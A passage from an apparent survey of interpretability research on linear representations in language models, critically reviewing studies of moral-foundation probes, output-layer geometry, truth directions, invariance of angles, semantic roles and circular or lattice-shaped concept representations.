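*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026) avoided this problem by using the same task for every foundation. The study focused on OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model from the research institute Ai2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, based on handwritten examples. In each pair, one sentence raised the moral concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. A separate linear probe for each foundation learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

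The study then measured the cosine similarity between the six probe directions and distinguished three possible patterns:

- Collapse: the directions are nearly the same, with similarities close to 1, so the model registers only that a text is about morality.
- Isolation: the directions are at right angles, with similarities close to 0, so the foundations have nothing in common.
- Integration: the directions are distinct but share a component, so the similarities lie in between.

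The average similarity was 0.26 at layer 7 and stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 from layer 6 to the last layer, where the directions were most stable. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model integrates the foundations. The pattern appeared early in training. The average rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

A positive average similarity could arise just from comparing every set of sentences with the same neutral text. Suppose care sentences lie at (1, 0, 0), fairness sentences at (0, 1, 0) and neutral sentences at (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the neutral point gives the directions (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though the care and fairness points are orthogonal. Reblitz-Richardson produced this effect with real hidden states, where six non-moral directions that shared one pool of neutral statements had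 an average similarity of 0.53.

In the main experiment, each foundation had its own neutral partners, which should largely cancel the effect. As a control, the study built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was only 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the non-moral ones don't.

It is less clear that the component the six foundations share is moral. Tense and topic have little to do with each other, whereas the foundations are all varieties of one theme. Six sports or six illnesses might also share a component, and the control doesn't rule this out. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared component could also reflect emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. The study had no control for that.

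### How distinct are the foundations?

Each of the six probes only had to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not care from fairness, so the care probe might also pick out sentences about fairness. A low cosine similarity between the two probes doesn't rule this out, as Ying and colleagues found with truth probes. Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the hidden states of moral sentences in the larger OLMo 2 7B without using labels. The groups barely matched the moral foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

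The small amount of data is a further limit. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences in a space with 2,048 dimensions, so many different directions would fit them perfectly. In the study, retraining the probes on resampled pairs gave directions with an average similarity of about 0.8 to the originals from layer 6 onwards, which is reasonably stable but leaves room for error in the angles. The probes were almost perfect on new sentences, but there were only 16 of these per foundation, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

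Reblitz-Richardson tried to replicate the result in OLMo 2 7B with 30 short scenarios written and validated by psychologists. The new directions had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 to the old ones for the same foundations. They had an average similarity to each other of up to 0.62, which Reblitz-Richardson counted as replicating the shared component. But all six new directions used the same neutral baseline, which alone could produce a similarity of around 0.5, so this result adds little support for a shared component.

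The study found no sign of the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. At layer 7, similarities average 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. The study also counted how many of the ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three fitted the data at least as well as the predicted split. With only ten splits, the p-value could not fall below 0.10, so the test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. At every layer, at least three other splits fitted as well or better, and the lowest p-value was 0.40. These results don't rule out a small effect.

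### What happens in a dilemma?

Reblitz-Richardson also tested cases where two foundations conflict, using 20 scenarios for each of the 15 possible pairs. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. A new probe for each pair learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral text. The study then asked how much of this dilemma direction could be built from the directions for the two foundations involved. If d is the dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, and a and b are the foundation directions, the score is

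S = |projection of d onto the plane through a and b|²

Suppose a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and d is (0.24, 0.24, 0.94). Projecting d onto the plane of a and b gives (0.24, 0.24, 0), so S is 0.24² + 0.24², or about 0.12. The remaining 88% of d's squared length lies along the third dimension, where both foundation vectors are zero.

The real average was very similar, at 0.118 when measured at each pair's best layer. Planes built from two foundations not in the dilemma scored 0.044. The dilemma directions therefore contain only a little that is specific to the concerns in conflict. The two foundations usually contributed about equally.

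The evidence doesn't establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The dilemmas were small stories, while the sentences used for the foundations were plain statements, so much of the unexplained 88% may reflect style, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Some of it is probably noise, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. The equal contributions are also weak evidence about whether the model represents a verdict, because a probe trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text wouldn't need to detect a verdict even if there were one.

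### A test on what people write

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. They subtracted the average hidden state for breaches of social convention from the average for each foundation. This contrast is more demanding than one with neutral text, because both sets of scenarios describe people behaving badly.

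Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. Every base model separated posts about each foundation from non-moral posts, but only slightly better than chance. The median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, and the best model averaged 0.66. Even these figures may be too high, because they come from the layer that worked best on the same posts. Yu and colleagues describe the models' encoding as "isomorphic to human judgment", which is far too strong a claim for scores this close to chance. Still, Reddit posts are very different from the one-sentence scenarios, so it is informative that the directions worked on them at all.

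The steering results are stronger. Yu and colleagues steered the models along each direction while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, answers about the matching foundation shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The researchers had searched all the layers for one with a steep and nearly linear response, so this result means only that almost every combination had such a layer.

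They also steered along a direction from authority to care and gave the models a different questionnaire, about general values. The answers changed as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases. Political self-descriptions became more liberal, as predicted, in only 4 of the 14 models. The directions clearly affect what models say about moral concerns, but their effect on related attitudes varies widely between models.

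### Where the two studies agree

Yu and colleagues didn't find the individualizing and binding groups either. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, and sanctity was separate from the others in 12.

The similarities Reblitz-Richardson reports fit this better than the study's summary suggests. The summary emphasises a pairing of care with sanctity, which fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. But in all three layers with a full set of reported similarities, care and sanctity are less alike than the average pair. At layers 7 and 15, they are the two foundations least similar to the rest, so they may have been grouped together only because neither fit with the others. In all three layers, fairness is closer to authority than to care, as in most of Yu and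 colleagues' models. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in two of the three layers.

The agreement is encouraging because the studies used different models, sentences and measures. But it doesn't show that models organise morality differently from people. Yu and colleagues cite surveys in which the relations between the foundations vary considerably across cultures, so the two groups may not be a stable feature of human judgement.

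The studies differ more in their interpretations. Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as support for several moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm, while Reblitz-Richardson stresses the component that the directions share. Neither result settles the dispute between the psychological theories. A defender of the harm theory can accept that betrayal and contamination are different topics, and that models separate them, and still argue that people condemn both because they perceive harm.

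### Moral concerns or choice of words?

A probe for authority might respond only to words such as "boss" and "court". Reblitz-Richardson's probes were 94 to 100% accurate at the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words into larger meanings. The study also averaged the hidden states over each sentence, so the first-layer probes received little more than information about which words the sentence contained.

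Yu and colleagues found similar hints when they used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the features closest to the care direction responded to descriptions of suffering. But other features were associated with a word or topic more than a moral concern. One that they classed under authority responded to mentions of assistants, including a passage about an assistant professor, and one classed under fairness responded to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies.

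The clearest negative result comes from *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), an October study of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi asked the models whether actions were acceptable, referring either to a social rule or to the consequences for those involved. One direction separated these two framings, another separated acceptable from unacceptable actions, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In the Qwen model that Shi examined most closely, adding the framing direction changed the answers about twice as much as adding a random one, but removing it had almost no effect.

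The framing probe correctly classified every new question built from the same templates. On 32 questions with fresh wording, it got 19 right, compared with about 16 for guessing and 24 for a simple keyword list. It also failed, with 52% accuracy, when Shi held out the deontology part of ETHICS, where the questions began with the same words under both framings. Steering along the direction had changed the model's output even though the direction was mostly tied to particular phrases, so such an effect doesn't show that a direction represents the concept researchers named it after.

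Single words can't explain all of these results. BERT's direction separated killing time from killing people, and Reblitz-Richardson's directions, though derived from plain statements, ranked the story-like dilemmas above matching neutral texts more than 90% of the time. The best explanation is probably that the directions reflect patterns of moral judgement that people express in writing, mixed with a good deal of vocabulary and style. Judgement and wording are hard to separate because models learn about people's judgements from the words people use. A better test would use texts in which the vocabulary suggests one moral concern and the situation raises another, such as a betrayal described entirely in the language of loyalty.

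### Moral facts and recorded opinion

Even if later probes pass such tests and predict how people would judge any situation, however it's described, this wouldn't show that the probes detect moral facts. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes, and others think they are all false.

For factual claims, researchers can compare a model's hidden states with something other than opinion. Anyone with an oven could check that the baking temperature in Slocum and colleagues' documents was wrong. No similar test can show whether BERT, the students or the online participants were right about eating meat. Answering that question takes moral argument, and further measurements of hidden states wouldn't help. The labels in all of these studies came from people or from models trained on what people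 had written, so even a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would match the moral facts only as far as the labels did. Schramowski and colleagues warn that models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

If a model were trained only on the writings of a society that approved of slavery, its moral direction would probably place slavery towards the good end. A realist and an anti-realist would agree on all the experiment's measurements, but the realist could say the direction is wrong about slavery, while the anti-realist could say it accurately records that society's attitudes.

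A realist could add that moral opinion has improved by coming closer to the moral facts, so a model trained on today's writing has picked up some of those facts too. That may be true, but it requires an independent reason to think that opinion follows the facts. Neat geometry in the model's representations doesn't provide one, because a probe could presumably also sort horoscopes by star sign, and that wouldn't support astrology.

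The results don't support anti-realism any more than they support realism. The directions seem to follow only what people have written, but the representation of the baking temperature also followed the documents, and there is still a fact about how hot the oven should be.

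## Does the geometry come from meaning or from how the models are built and described?

Some of the linearity in language models would be there whatever they had learned, because it follows from the formula that turns the last hidden state into predictions. The formula doesn't explain the directions in the middle layers, or why one direction can relate the words in many different pairs, but researchers have worked out how training might produce both. The angles between directions are a separate problem, because they can change without changing the model's behaviour at all.

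### What the output formula guarantees

A token's score is h·u, where h is the final hidden state and u is the token's output vector. Softmax divides exp(h·u) by a total that is the same for every token. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, this total cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(h·u(a)) / exp(h·u(b)) = exp(h·(u(a) − u(b)))

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the log-odds:

log(P(a) / P(b)) = h·(u(a) − u(b))

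The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state h, which is what a linear probe computes. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is (1, 0.2). The log-odds are 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2, so "queen" is exp(2.2), or about 9, times as likely as "king". If one of the two must come next, the probability of "queen" is about 90%.

The same holds for any two tokens, including "queen" and "teapot", and even for an untrained model with random weights. In experiments on truth that ask for the label TRUE or FALSE, some direction in the final hidden state must therefore separate the statements for which the model gives TRUE a higher probability than FALSE from the rest, whether or not the model has a general representation of truth.

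The formula gives each word pair its own direction, so the direction for "king" and "queen" could be completely unrelated to the one for "man" and "woman". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for shared directions in LLaMA 2 7B. They tested 27 concepts, including gender, verb forms and translation between languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of many word pairs and checked whether the difference for a pair left out of the average lined up with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

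The model learned these shared directions, and once they exist, other findings follow from the formula. For example, the French-to-Spanish direction from word pairs also separated French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, as one would expect, because a Spanish passage makes Spanish words more likely to come next.

The formula doesn't apply to the middle layers, where experiments tend to find the clearest directions. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They call the reason directions appear in these layers an open problem. One suggestion is that directions make information easy to retrieve, because each later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's entries and can extract a property that lies along a direction in one step. This would make directions useful, but it doesn't show that training will produce them, and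 Lee and colleagues consider the idea largely speculative.

### How training lines up word pairs

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for the shared directions. In their simplified picture of language, every token corresponds to a set of answers to yes-no questions, such as whether a person is royal and whether they are female. A context settles some of these questions and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

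Suppose the odds of female to male are the same for royals as for commoners in every context that leaves gender open. By the log-odds formula, the "queen" minus "king" vector and the "woman" minus "man" vector must give the same result as each other with each of these contexts' hidden states. In two dimensions, if the hidden states include (2, 1) and (1, 3), only one vector can give the right results with both, so the two differences must be identical. In more dimensions, they must match except in any dimensions that these contexts don't use.

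Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that equal odds are a strict condition, but they found that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, can also produce the same result. A context such as "She is the" indicates a female word, so the model should give the male word in any pair a probability near zero. This requires very large log-odds, which gradient descent produces by continually lengthening the difference between the two words' output vectors. The same contexts push the differences for all pairs that differ in gender in the same direction. Suppose the differences for two pairs start as exact opposites, (0, 1) and (0, −1). After the contexts move both by 10 along the first dimension, they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Jiang and colleagues proved that the similarity approaches 1 in a simplified version of the training problem.

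They also trained small models on three to seven random yes-no variables with random dependencies. The average cosine similarity between output differences for the same variable was between 0.97 and 1.00. Differences for separate variables were nearly perpendicular, even when the variables depended on each other. The data had no subject matter, so this kind of geometry can arise even when the symbols aren't about anything. In LLaMA 2, the directions for matching concepts also lined up better than those for unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations.

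The theory assumes, however, that text already reflects separate yes-no distinctions. It explains why a model would turn these distinctions into directions but not why language has them, and the reason may well have something to do with meaning.

### Why the alignment is rarely perfect

Jiang and colleagues' proof applies in the limit of endless training. Real networks usually fall short of perfect alignment. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculated the size of this shortfall for a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Yang and colleagues compared the step from circle to square among red items with the same step among blue ones.

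Suppose the step is (2, 1) for red items and (2, −1) for blue ones. The two steps share the part (2, 0), while the remaining part, (0, 1), changes sign with colour. If ν is the squared length of the changing part divided by that of the shared part, the cosine similarity between the steps is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In this case ν is 1/4 and α is 0.6. The final alignment in the network depends on ν for its inputs and ν for its targets, which are the outputs it learns to produce:

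α(final) = (1 − √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets))) / (1 + √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets)))

When ν is 1/4 for the inputs and 1/100 for the targets, the final alignment is 0.90. It reaches 1 only if the shape step is exactly the same for both colours in either the inputs or the targets. Clean labels can meet this condition, but the next word of a text is a much noisier target.

Some of the alignment comes from engineering choices. Networks that start training with smaller weights reach a higher peak alignment, and can stay close to perfect alignment for a long time before it declines. Yang and colleagues also proved that two common nonlinear functions never strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, on 18 sets of word pairs in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre". Replacing the nonlinear function in one MLP with a function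 that leaves its input unchanged improved the alignment in all 18 sets. Linear probes then generalised at least as well in 17 of them, and accuracy rose by an average of about one percentage point. The words and their translations stayed the same, so that part of the geometry came from how the model was built.

This theory doesn't explain why the middle layers of language models do so well. In its version for deep linear networks, alignment changes steadily from the input to the last layer, so it can't peak in between. The experiments on language models mostly measured probing and steering rather than this kind of alignment, but the mismatch suggests the theory is incomplete.

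The frequency of facts in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and others, who tried to predict the hidden state for an object, such as a capital, from that for its subject, such as a country. A single linear formula tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, and to fail for rarer combinations, such as companies and their CEOs. Nobody has established whether frequency causes the difference.

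### How a toy model comes to separate truth from falsehood

A direction for truth needs a different explanation, because truth doesn't distinguish one word from another. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it arises because statements tend to occur near others that share their truth value. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1% of the labels were "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would supply a "false" event.

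The toy model provides a clearer test. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. A model that detects a wrong attribute in the first pair can therefore assign a lower probability to the correct attribute in the second.

The trained model has only one layer, where the contributions of a subject and its attribute to the hidden state largely cancel if the two match and leave a remainder if they don't. Suppose a true pair produces the hidden state (1, 0) and two false pairs produce (1, 2) and (1, −2). No linear probe can separate true from false, because the true pair lies halfway between the false ones.

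The model then normalises each hidden state by dividing it by its length. The true pair stays at (1, 0), while the false pairs move to (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89). A threshold of 0.7 on the first number then separates the true pair from the false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their model has a truth direction only after this step. Normalisation also increases the scores for the second attribute after a true pair, which makes the model's prediction more confident.

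When 99% of the examples were true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases.

In the toy model, "true" means only that the training data usually pair a subject with an attribute. This may explain the cake experiment, in which a language model's hidden states came to represent a false baking temperature as true.

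Ravfogel and colleagues tested two consequences of the theory in Llama 3 8B. False sentences in the prompt made the correct answer in a later sentence less likely, by a factor of about 4.6 when there were two false sentences. Adding a truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that Llama's truth direction comes from cancellation and normalisation. Ravfogel and colleagues say this mechanism is probably not the only one.

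### Angles that change while the predictions stay the same

A model's predictions depend on its final hidden states and output vectors only through their products h·u. This makes it possible to change all the vectors without changing any prediction. For example, replace every final hidden state (x, y) with (x + y, y), and every output vector (a, b) with (a, b − a). The new product is

(x + y)a + y(b − a) = xa + yb

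which is the same as before. In the "queen" and "king" example, the hidden state (2, 1) becomes (3, 1) and the difference (1, 0.2) becomes (1, −0.8). The log-odds are 3 − 0.8, which is still 2.2.

The angles between hidden-state directions do change. The direction (1, 0) stays the same, but (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), so two directions that were at right angles now have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) allows this kind of change. Predictions alone therefore cannot determine whether two concepts are at right angles in the final layer.

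Some properties stay the same after the change. Parallel steps stay parallel, so the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" share a direction whichever description is chosen. A linear probe gives the same scores if its weights change to match. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes also stays the same, because the covariance matrix of the hidden states changes along with the probes. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, a 2024 theorem states that, under certain conditions, a linear property that holds in one model also holds in every other model with the same output probabilities.

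Inside the network, normalisation leaves much less freedom. The change from (x, y) to (x + y, y) keeps the length of (1, 0) at 1 but increases the length of (0, 1) to 1.41. If the next layer divides each hidden state by its length, adjusting that layer's weights can reverse the transformation but can't correct for these unequal changes in length. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve all lengths, but they also preserve all angles. Angles between hidden states in the middle layers are therefore less arbitrary than those in the last layer. They can still be a poor guide to how similarly two directions work, as Ying and colleagues' truth probes showed.

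Attention has more of this freedom. It determines how much one position draws on another by multiplying a "query" vector with a "key" vector, so changing the queries can offset a change to all the keys. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could delete the keys of different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function.

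### Choosing how to measure angles

Park, Choe and Veitch responded by choosing a measure of angle that reflects how concepts relate to each other. A word can change from English to French independently of changing from male to female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, so the directions for those two changes should be at right angles. The directions for English-to-French and English-to-Russian needn't be, because a word can't make both changes at once.

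They called a measure with this property a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assumed that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary says little about its gender, and likewise for other independent concepts. This led them to the formula

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ C⁻¹ w

where v and w are differences between output vectors, and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. Two directions are at right angles if the result is zero.

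A vocabulary of four words shows how this works. The last column uses the same change of description as before.

| Word | Output vector | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

At first, the gender step is (2, 0) and the language step is (0, 2), so they are at right angles. After the change, they are (2, −2) and (0, 2), and their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.71. But the covariance matrix also changes, and the causal inner product of the two steps is zero both before and after the change.

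The same formula converts a direction for reading a concept into one for steering it. Adding the new gender step (2, −2) to a hidden state would raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 8, but also lower those of "roi" over "king" by 4. Multiplying the step by C⁻¹ first gives (2, 0), which raises the gender log-odds by 4 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged. When Park, Choe and Veitch steered LLaMA 2 this way after the words "Long live the", "queen" rose from fourth place to first and "king" dropped out of the top five. In the same kind of experiment, the odds between "King" and "king" barely changed.

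Most of the 27 concepts were nearly at right angles by this measure, while related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. But requiring right angles doesn't single out one inner product. It leaves one free number per dimension. Park, Choe and Veitch had no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues object that such right angles turn up almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, and rescaling by the covariance can also push unrelated directions towards right angles. A similarity near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model has represented two concepts as independent. The exceptions are more informative, because the verb forms wouldn't group together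 by chance. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats structured departures from zero as signs of a remaining association between concepts. Other theories build on the same inner product, including the account in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) of how models represent one concept as including another.

In a later paper from the same research group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) question whether any single, fixed measure of distance is enough. They argue that two final hidden states should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. Even the halfway point between two hidden states then depends on whether we average the states or their predictions. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Averaging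 the predictions gives each city about 40% and leaves "the" at 19%. Averaging the hidden states gives each city only 24% and raises "the" to 52%, because it favours words that are plausible in both contexts.

A steering method based on this distinction shifts the probability-weighted average of the model's output vectors instead of adding a direction to the hidden state. In Gemma 3 4B, ordinary steering from "maintain" to "maintains" moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, whereas the new method moved it directly between the verb forms. A straight line through the final hidden states is therefore not always the best path from one concept to another. So far the theory covers only spaces that feed directly into softmax, not the middle layers.

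### Which descriptions count as the same?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* generalises the problem. It argues that a claim about a model's geometry is incomplete until researchers say which changes to the vectors would merely redescribe the same representation. Its title refers to the mathematical term for a set of such changes. The more changes researchers allow, the fewer properties they can attribute to the representation:

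| Changes that count as redescription | Examples of what stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Whether two steps are parallel, how many dimensions a set of states spans |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | Angles and cosine similarities |
| Rotation and a shift | Lengths, distances and steering strengths |

Two researchers who say that a model represents a concept linearly can be testing different hypotheses. One might mean that the step from one word to the other is parallel across word pairs, and the other that the concept's direction is at right angles to another concept's. Multiplying the representations by any invertible matrix keeps parallel steps parallel but can change the angles between directions, so the second claim depends on how angles are measured.

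The meaning of a claim can also shift within one study. In their work on refusal, Arditi and others computed a difference of means and added it at full length to hidden states to steer the model, but used only its direction for ablation. Both interventions worked, and they presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the steering result depends on the vector's length and the ablation result doesn't, so the two don't support exactly the same claim.

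One could object that the angles are facts about a single model, because training produces one set of weights. The paper accepts this, but argues that anyone who generalizes from the angles must first show that they are stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do. Vicidomini's comparison of truth directions provides some evidence of stability, since the angles between the directions for 33 kinds of fact formed a similar pattern in all 14 models. That pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights, although the models have similar designs and probably learned from much of the same text.

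## How far does the geometry extend, across concepts and across models?

Truth, sentiment and moral category leave out most of a sentence's meaning. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" describe different events, but they could both be true, and both describe something unpleasant and harmful. Probes for these three attributes could therefore give the two sentences identical scores.

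"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words. Suppose a model represented a sentence by adding up fixed vectors for its words, with "dog" at (1, 0) and "man" at (0, 1). The other words contribute the same amount to both sentences, so we can ignore them, and both totals are (1, 1). A theory of sentence meaning therefore has to tie each noun to its role, which is called binding. One simple way is to reserve the first two numbers for whoever bites, which linguists call the agent, and the last two for whoever gets bitten, the patient. The first sentence is then (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1, 0).

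### Who did what to whom

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for these roles in four language models. People's judgments of how similar two sentences are depend partly on whether the same participant is the agent in both. In the models, the overall similarity of two sentences' representations reflected their grammar but not their roles. Denning and colleagues also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units. However, some attention heads, the parallel components that carry out the attention step, captured the roles reliably and independently of grammar.

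The models can therefore identify who bit whom, but this affects their representations much less than it affects people's judgements. The result may depend on the models and methods, since *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies recovered semantic roles from the activations of ELMo and BERT. Overall similarity is also a coarse measure, so a difference too small to affect it could still be important in later layers.

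One possible explanation is that a model doesn't need to represent the whole event in one vector. It keeps a hidden state for every token, and attention can retrieve information from the right one when a later word depends on who did the biting. If so, the meaning of the sentence would be spread over several vectors and the operations that connect them.

### Subtracting grammar and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni tried to isolate the content of whole sentences, using about 2,000 short English sentences and DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their paper, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), was accepted at the machine learning conference ICML.

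For a sentence such as "We must carefully observe the rules", they collected others with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars". Averaging the vectors of these others should cancel out their unrelated meanings and leave mostly grammar. They also translated the original sentence into six languages and averaged the translations, which should keep the meaning and cancel out much of the grammar. They then used the ablation formula to remove the part of the original sentence's vector that lay along one of these averages.

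They tested the result by checking whether a linear probe could identify the sentence's sequence of parts of speech and whether a similarity search placed the sentence's English paraphrase among its three closest matches.

| What was removed | Grammar identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| The sentence's own grammar average | 10% | 90% |
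| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| Another sentence's grammar average | 81% | 85% |

The grammar average evidently captures most of the information the probe uses, and removing it doesn't stop the search from finding paraphrases. The meaning average is less complete, because the search still found paraphrases for 66% of the sentences after it was removed. Each figure comes from whichever layer gave the best result, so the 66% may come from a layer where the removal had relatively little effect.

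In a separate comparison of nearest neighbours, removing the meaning average hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar average made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that this is because grammar includes information such as each noun's position relative to the verb. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in those layers.

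The sentences about the dog and the man have the same sequence of parts of speech, so their grammar averages would be nearly identical. Only the meaning average could distinguish them, and the paraphrase test doesn't show whether it would. Most of the competing paraphrases were about unrelated topics, so a vector that represented only the topic could have been enough to identify the right one.

Each sentence also needed its own meaning average. Translations of a sentence share much of their representation, which is a real discovery, but it doesn't explain how the model builds that shared part from "dog", "man" and "bit".

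### Days of the week on a circle

Even single concepts don't always correspond to single directions. The days of the week have an order, but Sunday comes just before Monday, so a straight line would put these neighbouring days at opposite ends. Engels and others, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that language models represent both the days of the week and the months in circles.

An idealised version places the days at equal angles, with Monday as day 0:

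position of day k = (cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

On a circle with the seven days evenly spaced, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday are equally far from Monday because each is one day away. Moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51.4°. To find the day four days after Friday, start at Friday's angle of 205.7° and rotate by another 205.7°. The result, 411.4°, is the same angle as 51.4°, which is Tuesday. On a line numbered from 0 to 6, the same sum is 4 + 4 = 8, which isn't a day. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Engels and others found that the models use their circles in this kind of arithmetic.

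No single direction can capture the circular order of the days. The horizontal direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, and any other direction would put some days out of order. But a separate linear probe could still detect each day perfectly. Along Monday's own direction, Monday scores 1 and the next highest days score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Someone who trained seven such probes would find seven successful "day directions" and could easily miss that the days form a circle.

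Steering in a straight line can fail too. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where there are no days. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

The circle is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. It is less of a problem for linear methods, because it lies in a plane, which two directions can define.

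Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley developed a more general theory of such shapes, which they call representation manifolds. A manifold can be a circle, another curve or a curved surface, and the hidden state moves along it as the concept changes. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, which other researchers found for numbers in two-digit addition and the periodic table. A spiral can combine a line with a circle. For example, 13 and 23 could be at the same angle because they end in the same digit, but at different heights because 23 is larger. Straight lines often seem to be enough for concepts with a simple order, such as the latitudes of places and the release dates of books.

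### Categories as regions

Some concepts include others, as "bird" includes "eagle". Xiong proposes that models represent these relations as a lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept that covers both and a most general concept that falls under both. The proposal combines attribute directions with formal concept analysis, which defines a concept by a set of objects and the attributes they all share.

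Suppose the first number of a hidden state is positive for things with feathers, and the second is positive for things that hunt. An eagle might be at (2, 1), a sparrow at (1, −1) and a wolf at (−1, 2). Each attribute divides the plane in half. The eagle and the sparrow are in the feathered half, and the eagle and the wolf are in the hunting half, so only the eagle is in the overlap, "feathered hunter". Adding attributes makes a concept's region smaller.

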